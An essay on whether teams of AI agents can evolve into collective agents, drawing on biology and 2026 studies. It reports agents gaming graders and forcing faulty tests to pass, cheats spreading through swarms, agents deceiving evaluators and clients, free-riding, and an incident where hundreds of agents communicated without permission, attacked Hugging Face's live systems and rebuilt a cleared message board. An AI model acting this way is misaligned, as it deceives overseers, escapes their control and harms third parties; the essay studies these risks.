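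Bourke wrote the 2023 review partly to answer this argument. The review defines two parties as being in conflict when the outcome that would best spread one party's genes differs from the outcome that would best spread the other's. Bourke agrees that, by this definition, there was no conflict when multicellular bodies first evolved. The first bodies had few cells, so harmful mutations rarely had time to arise.

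But Bourke points out that the founding cells had already controlled older conflicts, such as those with selfish mobile elements in their own genomes. As bodies grew larger, mutations became more common and cancer became a real danger. Cancer also damages growth and survival, which counts against the idea that later conflicts only affect how a body divides its resources. If conflict destroyed some early lineages, biologists can't observe them today, so the stability of the surviving ones may be misleading.

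Bourke also argues that insect colonies had more conflict at their origin than bodies did, because a colony is a family and not a clone. The table shows how relatedness changes if a worker in an early termite colony replaces the queen.

| | Relatedness to the young if the queen keeps breeding | Relatedness to the young if the worker takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The worker that takes over | 0.5 | 0.5 |
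| The old queen | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Any other worker | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A cell in a clone, whichever cell reproduces | 1 | 1 |

The worker that takes over loses nothing, but everyone else loses something. In a clone, which cell reproduces makes no difference to how well any cell's genes do.

In *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024) take a position close to Bourke's. They call the body's clonality fragile because cancer and cells from other individuals constantly challenge it. The two sides therefore disagree more about what it took to keep large bodies together than about the first small ones.

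### What an agent could gain by defecting

Ten agents that run on the same weights are more alike than the cells of a body, because copying weights introduces no mutations, so a bottleneck can hardly make them more alike. Even if relatedness in the parent group were only 0.99, reducing the number of founders from 100 to one would raise relatedness by less than one percentage point.

Identical weights don't guarantee that selection favours cooperation. If every rival team runs on the same weights, selection can act only on what differs, such as prompts, adapters and memories. Like a cell with a new mutation, an agent with a unique memory entry has no relatives at that entry. A bottleneck could still matter, for example, when a whole team starts from one agent's notes.

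Even so, the agent usually cannot benefit the way a cancer cell does. Suppose a memory entry leads one agent in a team of ten to use half the team's computing budget and leave the checking to others. If the operator copies the whole team, that agent has used more resources but leaves no more descendants than any of the other nine. If its behaviour makes the team fail, the operator may discard all ten.

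### When success brings more copies

This protection disappears if how often an agent is copied depends on its own results. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a market where copying depended on profit. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions, and only their prompts differed. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When one went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was an altered copy of one from the five most profitable agents. The agents knew nothing about the payments and got no feedback.

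In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another version, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that they wrote. An agent that wrote the starting average of 309 tokens per question would go bankrupt in the fifth round. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single original agent.

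Accuracy fell even though nobody rewarded wrong answers, because the model needs tokens to work through a calculation and selection for short answers removed the working. When the program replaced agents at random, accuracy didn't fall, which suggests that rewriting the prompts wasn't the cause. These agents never worked together, but if an operator penalized each member of a team for its own token use and copied the members that used the fewest, the agents might come to leave the hard work to one another.

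Popularity can have the same effect as money. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who copy the AI model and instructions of more successful users. Selfish instructions can then spread if they benefit their user at other people's expense. In nine combinations of AI model and game, agents with selfish instructions cooperated 8% to 28% of the time.

Ratings are a third route. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a model in which an AI's reproductive success is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive its evaluators. If the two evolve independently, selection increases both. Judging AI systems by objective criteria would remove the advantage of deceiving people, although systems might still exploit flaws in the criteria.

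### Conflicting instructions and rewards

Agents can also work against each other even when neither leaves more copies than the other. Two copies of one model, with identical weights, might negotiate the sale of a house, one for the buyer and one for the seller. Their instructions conflict because each has a different principal (the person or organisation it acts for), and every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar less for the seller.

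*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similarity leads models to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version of this game, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Of the nine models tested, all but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time when they knew nothing about the other player.

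The researchers then gave each model a score for how similar the other player was to it. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but defected again at higher scores. Cooperation was also much harder to get with more than two players, and teams usually have more than two.

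The researchers' mathematical theory shows why a similar opponent can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose both players plan to cooperate and one considers defecting. If the other player would make the same switch with probability b, defecting earns an average of 1 × b + 5 × (1 − b), or 5 − 4b. When b is above one half, this is less than the 3 points from cooperating. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

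The models' written reasoning nearly always appealed to their own score and rarely to the players' combined welfare. So when copies cooperate in this game, they seem to do so because they expect to choose alike. Cells in a body instead cooperate because they share descendants. The copies' expectation of choosing alike weakens if they have different prompts, as agents in a team usually do.

Rewarding each agent separately also creates conflict. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a cooking task in which one learning agent supplies ingredients and another puts them in place. The agents learned to cooperate when both received credit for each ingredient placed, but when only the agent that placed it got credit, their joint score fell by about 65 points to nearly zero. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts and revised their own strategies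 afterwards. They drifted towards deceiving clients, which won them bids without making them any better at the work.

Developers can avoid this conflict by giving the whole team one reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on a collective reward, with no individual credit, and lets the agents learn their own roles. But a shared reward can produce free-riding, in which one agent contributes almost nothing and receives the same reward as the rest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding as a recurring failure of such training.

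The idle agent may gain nothing from being idle, even though idling looks like cheating. Suppose a team succeeds 80% of the time when everyone works and 79% of the time when one agent doesn't. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 25,000 runs of each kind, so training does little to change the idle agent's behavior. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) likewise traces "lazy agents" to the mathematical form of the training objective. The remedy in such cases is a better training signal, since the agents' interests already agree.

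### How cheating spread through a swarm

Two studies from 2026 show agents behaving badly in groups where none of them could reproduce. In the first, a case study from Google DeepMind, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro were given 71 mathematics problems and told not to cheat, according to Clark in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*. When an automatic grader accepted a solution, the solution went into a library that every agent could read, and the problem left the pool.

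In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the grader accepted invalid solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine did so readily, while five hesitated and gave in after seeing cheats take the problems they were working on. Another 24 refused and objected. Some of them warned the others or reported the flaw, and one stopped work in protest. But nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints, and the agents could not remove an invalid solution. The other 62 never noticed, because the problems ran out so quickly.

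The agents were in some conflict because they were competing for a limited number of problems. But a cheating agent gained only credit, and the swarm didn't fill up with its copies. The cheating method spread to other agents through the library and messages.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit its correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade forcing the test to pass, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, labeled to show which ones the system had accepted. The rates below are for one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

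| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

The weights never changed, so the difference came from what the agents read. Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied it despite the reversal, perhaps because they had seen a method that worked.

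Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheat. Every agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds. Each network had the same 256 places throughout, so cheating spread because agents changed their behaviour, whereas a mutant spreads in a tumour because it leaves more cells.

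The habit didn't always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the handover was a kind of bottleneck that removed most of the effect. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

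### When a cheat spreads and when it fades

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) identifies when copying makes a cheat more common. In experiments at Meta, small models that had learned to cheat during training supplied example code to other models. In some runs, each agent learned from the previous agent's work. Code went on to the next agent only if it passed the tests, whether or not it was honest.

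Suppose a small share x of the passing solutions are cheats, and each agent reads k of them. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that it uses a cheat after seeing one, and u the chance that it passes the tests when it hasn't seen any. Each attempt produces about kxθ new cheats and u passing solutions, so the share of cheats in the next round is x multiplied by:

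R = kθ/u

A cheat spreads if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of using a cheat, R is 0.6 on easy tasks that agents pass 80% of the time, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. On hard tasks that they pass 20% of the time, R is 2.5, so the cheat spreads even though the agents are no more willing to use it.

The formula contains no birth rate for agents. The cheat multiplies instead, passing between agents as a plasmid passes between bacteria. In one set of chains, the comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive as it spread. Removing the agent that started the cheat would not have helped, because in several chains the cheat persisted after its original source had gone. According to *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026), copying also explains much of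 the behaviour of the agents that traded answers on a public wiki in mid-2026.

In the Meta study, cheating could also bring an agent more work. A coordinating agent assigned each task to one of four coders based on their past results. Several of the models that played this role chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same coder. If an operator then made extra copies of the busiest agents, cheating would also spread by reproduction, but the experiment didn't include that step.

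### Copies that fail together

A team with no internal conflict can still behave badly, and if its members are copies, they may all do so at once. Suppose three agents review a program and each misses 10% of serious faults. All three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. If half of each agent's misses come from a blind spot in the shared model, all three miss about 5% of faults, and adding seven more copies hardly reduces that rate.

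How often an agent copies a cheat also depends on its model. When the Meta researchers supplied ten examples from their more influential source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A team whose agents all run the same model is therefore likely to be mostly resistant or mostly vulnerable.

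Mixing models should make such failures less uniform but can't make them independent. Kundu and colleagues cite research that found similar errors in models from different companies. A model that doesn't cheat at first may also do so later. GPT-5.5 hardly ever cheated on its first attempt, but with examples from the same source, it cheated in 15% to 25% of cases when that attempt failed and it could try again.

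Copies don't always fail together, however. In one of Vaid's experiments, the same model wrote code as a worker and checked it as a reviewer. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though that cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. So giving one copy a different job can catch a failure that the others share, provided that copy doesn't rely on the same misleading evidence. In the Meta study, separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats, but most of these reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed its tests.

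## Whether a selected unit is also a goal-directed one

When a cheat spreads through a swarm, the agents can look like parts of one larger agent that wants to cheat, but they may only be copying one another. A group wouldn't gain an aim of its own by becoming a unit of selection either. A group can be a unit of selection, a collective agent, both or neither:

| | Collective agent | Not a collective agent |
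|---|---|---|
| **Unit of selection** | A honeybee colony | A bred team whose agents follow fixed scripts |
| **Not a unit of selection** | An ambulance crew | A thousand copies of a model serving different customers |

A honeybee colony produces offspring colonies and also behaves as if it had one goal. If someone swaps the sugar solutions in two feeders, most of the colony's foragers end up at the feeder that is now richer, although few of them have visited both.

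If a breeding program penalizes computing time, teams that use little of it can fill the pool without aiming to save it. A team whose agents follow fixed scripts, for example, would work the same way if the penalty were removed.

An ambulance crew takes another route when a road closes, so you can predict its behaviour from the goal of getting the patient to hospital. But the crew doesn't start new crews. The thousand copies have no shared goal that predicts what they do together, and they leave no offspring as a group.

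Prieto argues in *Individuality and Selection Redux* that something can take part in selection without being an individual in any strong sense. Prieto also describes the philosopher Samir Okasha's distinction between two kinds of agent in evolution. One is a living thing whose adaptations all serve one overall goal, and the other is the process of evolution itself. If computing became more expensive and the breeding program penalized its use more heavily, later teams would use less computing. The breeding process would then respond to the price much as an agent would, even though no team within it could respond to the price itself.

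### A test based on interventions

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal test for when a group is an agent. The test starts with a detailed causal model of the group, which contains each member's decision, the things those decisions affect, and the rule that determines each of these. A member's policy is the rule that determines its decision. An experimenter can change any rule, such as the one that sets the payoffs, and see which policies change in response.

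A member counts as an agent if its policy is always the best one for some goal. The goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and the best policy has the highest expected utility given all the other rules. This condition alone is too easy to meet, because anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. An agent therefore counts as non-trivial only if some change in the other rules changes its behaviour.

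The next step is to build a simpler model in which one decision stands for the whole group. A function τ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and a function ω does the same for interventions. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

P(τ(V)) in the detailed model after y = P(V\*) in the simple model after ω(y)

where V stands for the detailed outcomes and V\* for the simple ones. You can work out what every member will do and then summarise the result, or you can summarise the change and work out what a single agent would do. Both methods must give the same forecast. If they do, and the single decision in the simple model is a non-trivial agent, the group is a collective agent.

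The test uses interventions because two groups can behave identically until something changes. A crew that takes the same road every day might be trying to reach the hospital quickly or following a fixed route. We could find out by closing the road and seeing whether the crew looks for another quick way there.

Jørgensen and colleagues look only at behaviour, and they don't claim that behaviour is all there is to agency. Many philosophers require more of a group agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit, for example, require it to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a way of processing both.

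### Two parts that pursue reward only together

Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and, through it, the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward and the critic's is to predict accurately, so neither has the goal of getting a high reward.

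In an invented case with two actions and two states, action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.7. An experimenter then swaps the payoffs of the two states.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reward in state 0 | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of a reward in state 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Critic's prediction for action 0 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
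| Critic's prediction for action 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Actor's choice | Action 1 | Action 0 |

A single agent maximizing reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any payoffs and any effects of the actions, so the actor and critic together are a collective agent whose goal is reward. The actor alone is not such an agent, because if the experimenter swapped the payoffs but froze the critic's predictions, the actor would keep choosing action 1 and average 0.34 instead of 0.74.

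The result also solves a puzzle about incentives. A standard method for reading incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither part has an incentive to influence the state, yet the whole system does influence it to get reward. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a single-agent model might describe the system, but gave no argument for this.

The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. Real critics make mistakes, so the single-agent model would usually approximate a real system.

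### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two agents can have the same goal and still fail the test. Suppose two coding agents each choose between an old file format and a new one. The team earns 1 point if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. If both use the old format, neither can improve the score by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick the new format. The single-agent model therefore predicts only the new format, although the pair could settle on either.

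Jørgensen and colleagues, who give this example in abstract form, show that the pair passes the test if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Each then sees that the new format leads to 2 points and the old one to 1. Copies of one model might reason similarly if they expect to choose alike, as most of the models in Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma seemed to when the other player was similar enough. So whether a team of copies is a collective agent may depend on what each copy believes about the others, as well as on what it wants.

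### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the idea on larger groups, in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, q, up to a point, but the world total, Q, harms them. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers intervened by lowering citizens' taste for pollution (the number a), as a tax or a campaign might.

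They then treated each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form and tried to predict how much it would pollute. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the country's. They tested its predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with a forecast that pollution would stay the same.

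| Voting rule | How a country sets its pollution | Error with countries as agents | Error if forecasting no change | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | The country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
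| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, a country is an agent in this model because its citizens' utilities add up to a function with the same form as each citizen's, and the rule picks the level that maximises that sum. The small remaining error comes from estimating the translation. No such proof exists for median voting, but the single-agent model still predicts well.

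When a random dictator decides for each country, the country still acts on someone's goal, but that goal changes with every draw, so a model that gives the country one lasting goal predicts badly. If this carries over to AI teams, a team that takes the median of its agents' estimates could behave much more like one agent than a team that lets a randomly chosen member decide, even if both teams have the same members.

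However, the forecast of no change is a weak comparison. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without giving countries any goals, might do as well as the model that treats countries as agents. The simulation is therefore evidence that treating countries as agents helps predict their behavior, but it doesn't show that predicting it requires giving them goals.

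### Groups that can't be collective agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't pass the test for being a non-trivial agent if none of its members ever change their policies when the rules around them change. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps all the information that goes into the group's decision.

A member with a fixed policy can still react to what happens. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room falls below 20 °C. But if someone connects the same switch to an air conditioner, the thermostat will keep cooling a cold room. A building full of such thermostats is not a collective agent, and neither is the bred team of fixed scripts, no matter how many generations of selection it has been through.

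Language models are harder to classify. Their weights usually stay fixed while they work, but they may act differently after reading that the payoffs have changed. If the causal model includes that message as an input, the agent has one fixed policy that responds to messages. If it doesn't, the agent seems to change its policy when the payoffs change, and the proof no longer applies. The classification of a team can therefore depend on what the analyst includes in the causal model.

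Jørgensen and colleagues describe the proof as a first example of its kind. They hope similar results could help check AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate could fail if the debaters secretly worked towards a shared goal instead of exposing each other's errors. The current framework covers only behaviour that has settled down, not agents that are still learning or whose strategies go round in cycles. They leave applying it to teams of language models for future work.

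### Routes to group agency without reproduction

This test doesn't involve offspring, and researchers who worry about groups of AI agents also describe routes to group agency that don't involve them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists seven factors that make groups of AI systems risky. One is "emergent agency", where systems that are harmless separately might combine into something with new goals or abilities. Selection pressures are a separate factor, though the paper allows that the factors can overlap.

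*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) considers how AI systems with human-level general ability might form groups more capable than any human organisation. People could design such a group, for instance as a fully automated company. It could also emerge from a market in which agents trade services and prices coordinate the work, or a central agent could direct many copies. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people exchange information slowly, whereas a central AI could communicate with every member directly.

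The report also describes groups that become more efficient through specialisation and use the resources this frees to add members, which allows further specialisation. By Rainey's standard, this is growth rather than reproduction.

All these routes are predictions about future systems. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of agents often gain efficiency from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, and they leave open how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together. Coordination alone wouldn't make such a group a collective agent. An automated company, for example, could divide its work very efficiently and still have no stable goal.

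### Becoming one individual through something like learning

A group might also begin to act as a whole before it reproduces as a whole. *Design for an Individual* (Watson, Levin and Buckley, 2022) starts from a circular problem like the one Rainey and Kerr addressed for the germline. Selection between bodies can't explain the arrangements that first let bodies reproduce as units, such as a bottleneck. Those arrangements must have come from selection on separate cells, even though they eventually limited what each cell could do for itself.

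Watson and colleagues propose that relationships between cells can change the way connections in a neural network do. Some networks learn without a teacher or a central controller. In the simplest version, the connection between two units gets stronger when both are active at once. Each change depends only on those two units, yet the whole network can learn to store patterns and complete them from fragments. In the same way, selection on the parts of a group might organise their relationships even if the parts are unrelated and the groups don't compete.

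One hypothesis is that a new individual forms when the whole depends on its parts in a way that adding up their separate contributions cannot capture. For example, a team of two agents succeeds if one writes code and the other tests it. It fails if both write, because nobody finds the bugs, or if both test, because there is no code to test.

The team succeeds only when exactly one agent writes. Suppose a formula gives the team w₁ points if the first agent writes and w₂ points if the second does, and predicts success when the total is above a threshold t. A team with one writer succeeds, so w₁ and w₂ must both be above t. A team with no writers scores zero and fails, so t can't be negative. Then w₁ + w₂ is also above t, and the formula wrongly predicts success when both agents write. Adding separate scores for the two agents therefore can't correctly predict the team's result in every case.

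A neural network needs an intermediate layer of units to learn a relationship like this, which is why Watson and colleagues compare the major transitions to deep learning. They apply the idea separately to how a group behaves and how it evolves, so a group's behaviour could depend on its parts in this inseparable way before its evolution does.

Something similar might happen among AI agents if they kept working with partners that had helped them before. EVOCHAMBER's records of which pairs work well together have a related effect, although central software keeps those records and picks the teams. But changing relationships can also break groups up. Watson and colleagues point out that cells in a favourable group structure might evolve to disperse. Similarly, an agent that could choose its partners might learn to avoid teams that left it all the checking. Watson and colleagues' proposal is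 theoretical, and its central claim that evolution and learning are equivalent in this respect still needs testing in real transitions.

### Coordinated agents in mid-2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission during a security test in which they should have worked separately. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about 700 of them took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They divided up the work and passed some of it to successors, so the group outlasted some of its members. It lasted by recruiting agents rather than by founding new groups like itself.

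Observers disagree about whether this amounted to collective agency. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as an organisation with a sprawling hierarchy. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, sees "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The agents treated the group's conventions as reasons to act, but the group had no stable membership and no single procedure for making decisions. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* offers two overlapping explanations. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may have been an agent in its own right with worse aims than its members. Rao's AI-assisted essay *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* points out that nobody has shown that the agents invented a new final goal.

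The dispute is partly about motives. The post *When models identify as a swarm* suggests that the agents may have come to see themselves as members of a collective. A commenter replies that they more likely traded favours, each hoping for help with its own task. The post's author sees evidence for both explanations and thinks settling the matter would require the full transcripts.

One could help separate these explanations by removing any benefit that helping others brings to an agent's own task. An agent that traded favours would then stop helping, while one that served the group's goal would continue. Anderson reports an accidental intervention in which OpenAI cleared the agents' shared message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. A single agent with a persistent goal would have done that, but so would many favour-trading agents who all found the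 board useful.

In Grinbaum's account, some agents risked ending their own runs in experiments to get information that would help others. This is hard to explain as a trade, because an agent whose run has ended can't receive a favour in return. But when recruiting for these experiments, other agents deliberately chose members with little computing budget left, so the recruits had less to lose.

### What selection could add

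A group agent that doesn't reproduce may lose its goal when the group ends. Suppose operators shut down 10% of groups each week. A particular group then has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a year (0.9^52). Now let each surviving group also have a 20% chance each week of founding another group with the same goal. After one week, a single group has become no groups with probability 0.1, one group with probability 0.72, or two with probability 0.18. The chance x that its line eventually dies out therefore satisfies

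x = 0.1 + 0.72x + 0.18x²

The smaller solution, about 0.56, applies. If there is room for more groups, the goal therefore has about a 44% chance of lasting indefinitely, even though no single group is any harder to shut down.

Selection could also make groups better at pursuing a goal. Suppose a group reliably pursues its goal only if it has five particular habits, such as checking its progress and explaining the goal to new members. If each habit arises independently in a tenth of groups, only about one group in 100,000 will have all five by chance. But if groups with one useful habit start more new groups, and those groups inherit the habit, it becomes common. Other habits can then arise in groups that already have it, so selection can build up a combination that would almost never appear all at once.

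Anderson argues that merely shutting groups down can have some of this effect, since the groups that survive will tend to be those with the most persistent goals. Suppose 10 of 100 groups have a 90% chance of surviving each round of shutdowns and the other 90 have a 30% chance. After three rounds, the more persistent groups will make up about 75% of the survivors. But only about ten groups will be left, and none of them will have become more persistent. For groups to become more persistent over generations, the survivors must found new groups that inherit the traits that helped them survive.

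Anderson also expects groups to drift towards more ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others. Anderson acknowledges that the 2026 incident is mixed evidence for this, since the group kept to the modest aim of getting the answers to its test.

Accounts of the incident could also enter the training data of later models and make them slightly more likely to form such groups, though Anderson doesn't expect a large effect. Like any change to a model's master weights, this one would affect every team running on the new model, so selection between groups could not refine it.

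Selection can refine a group's goal only if new groups inherit the goal or whatever produces it, such as prompts, notes or a way of making decisions. Selection would favour whichever goals led to more copies, whether or not the original group had them. If a breeder copied the teams that finished fastest, a team that aimed for careful work would leave fewer descendants than one that aimed for speed.
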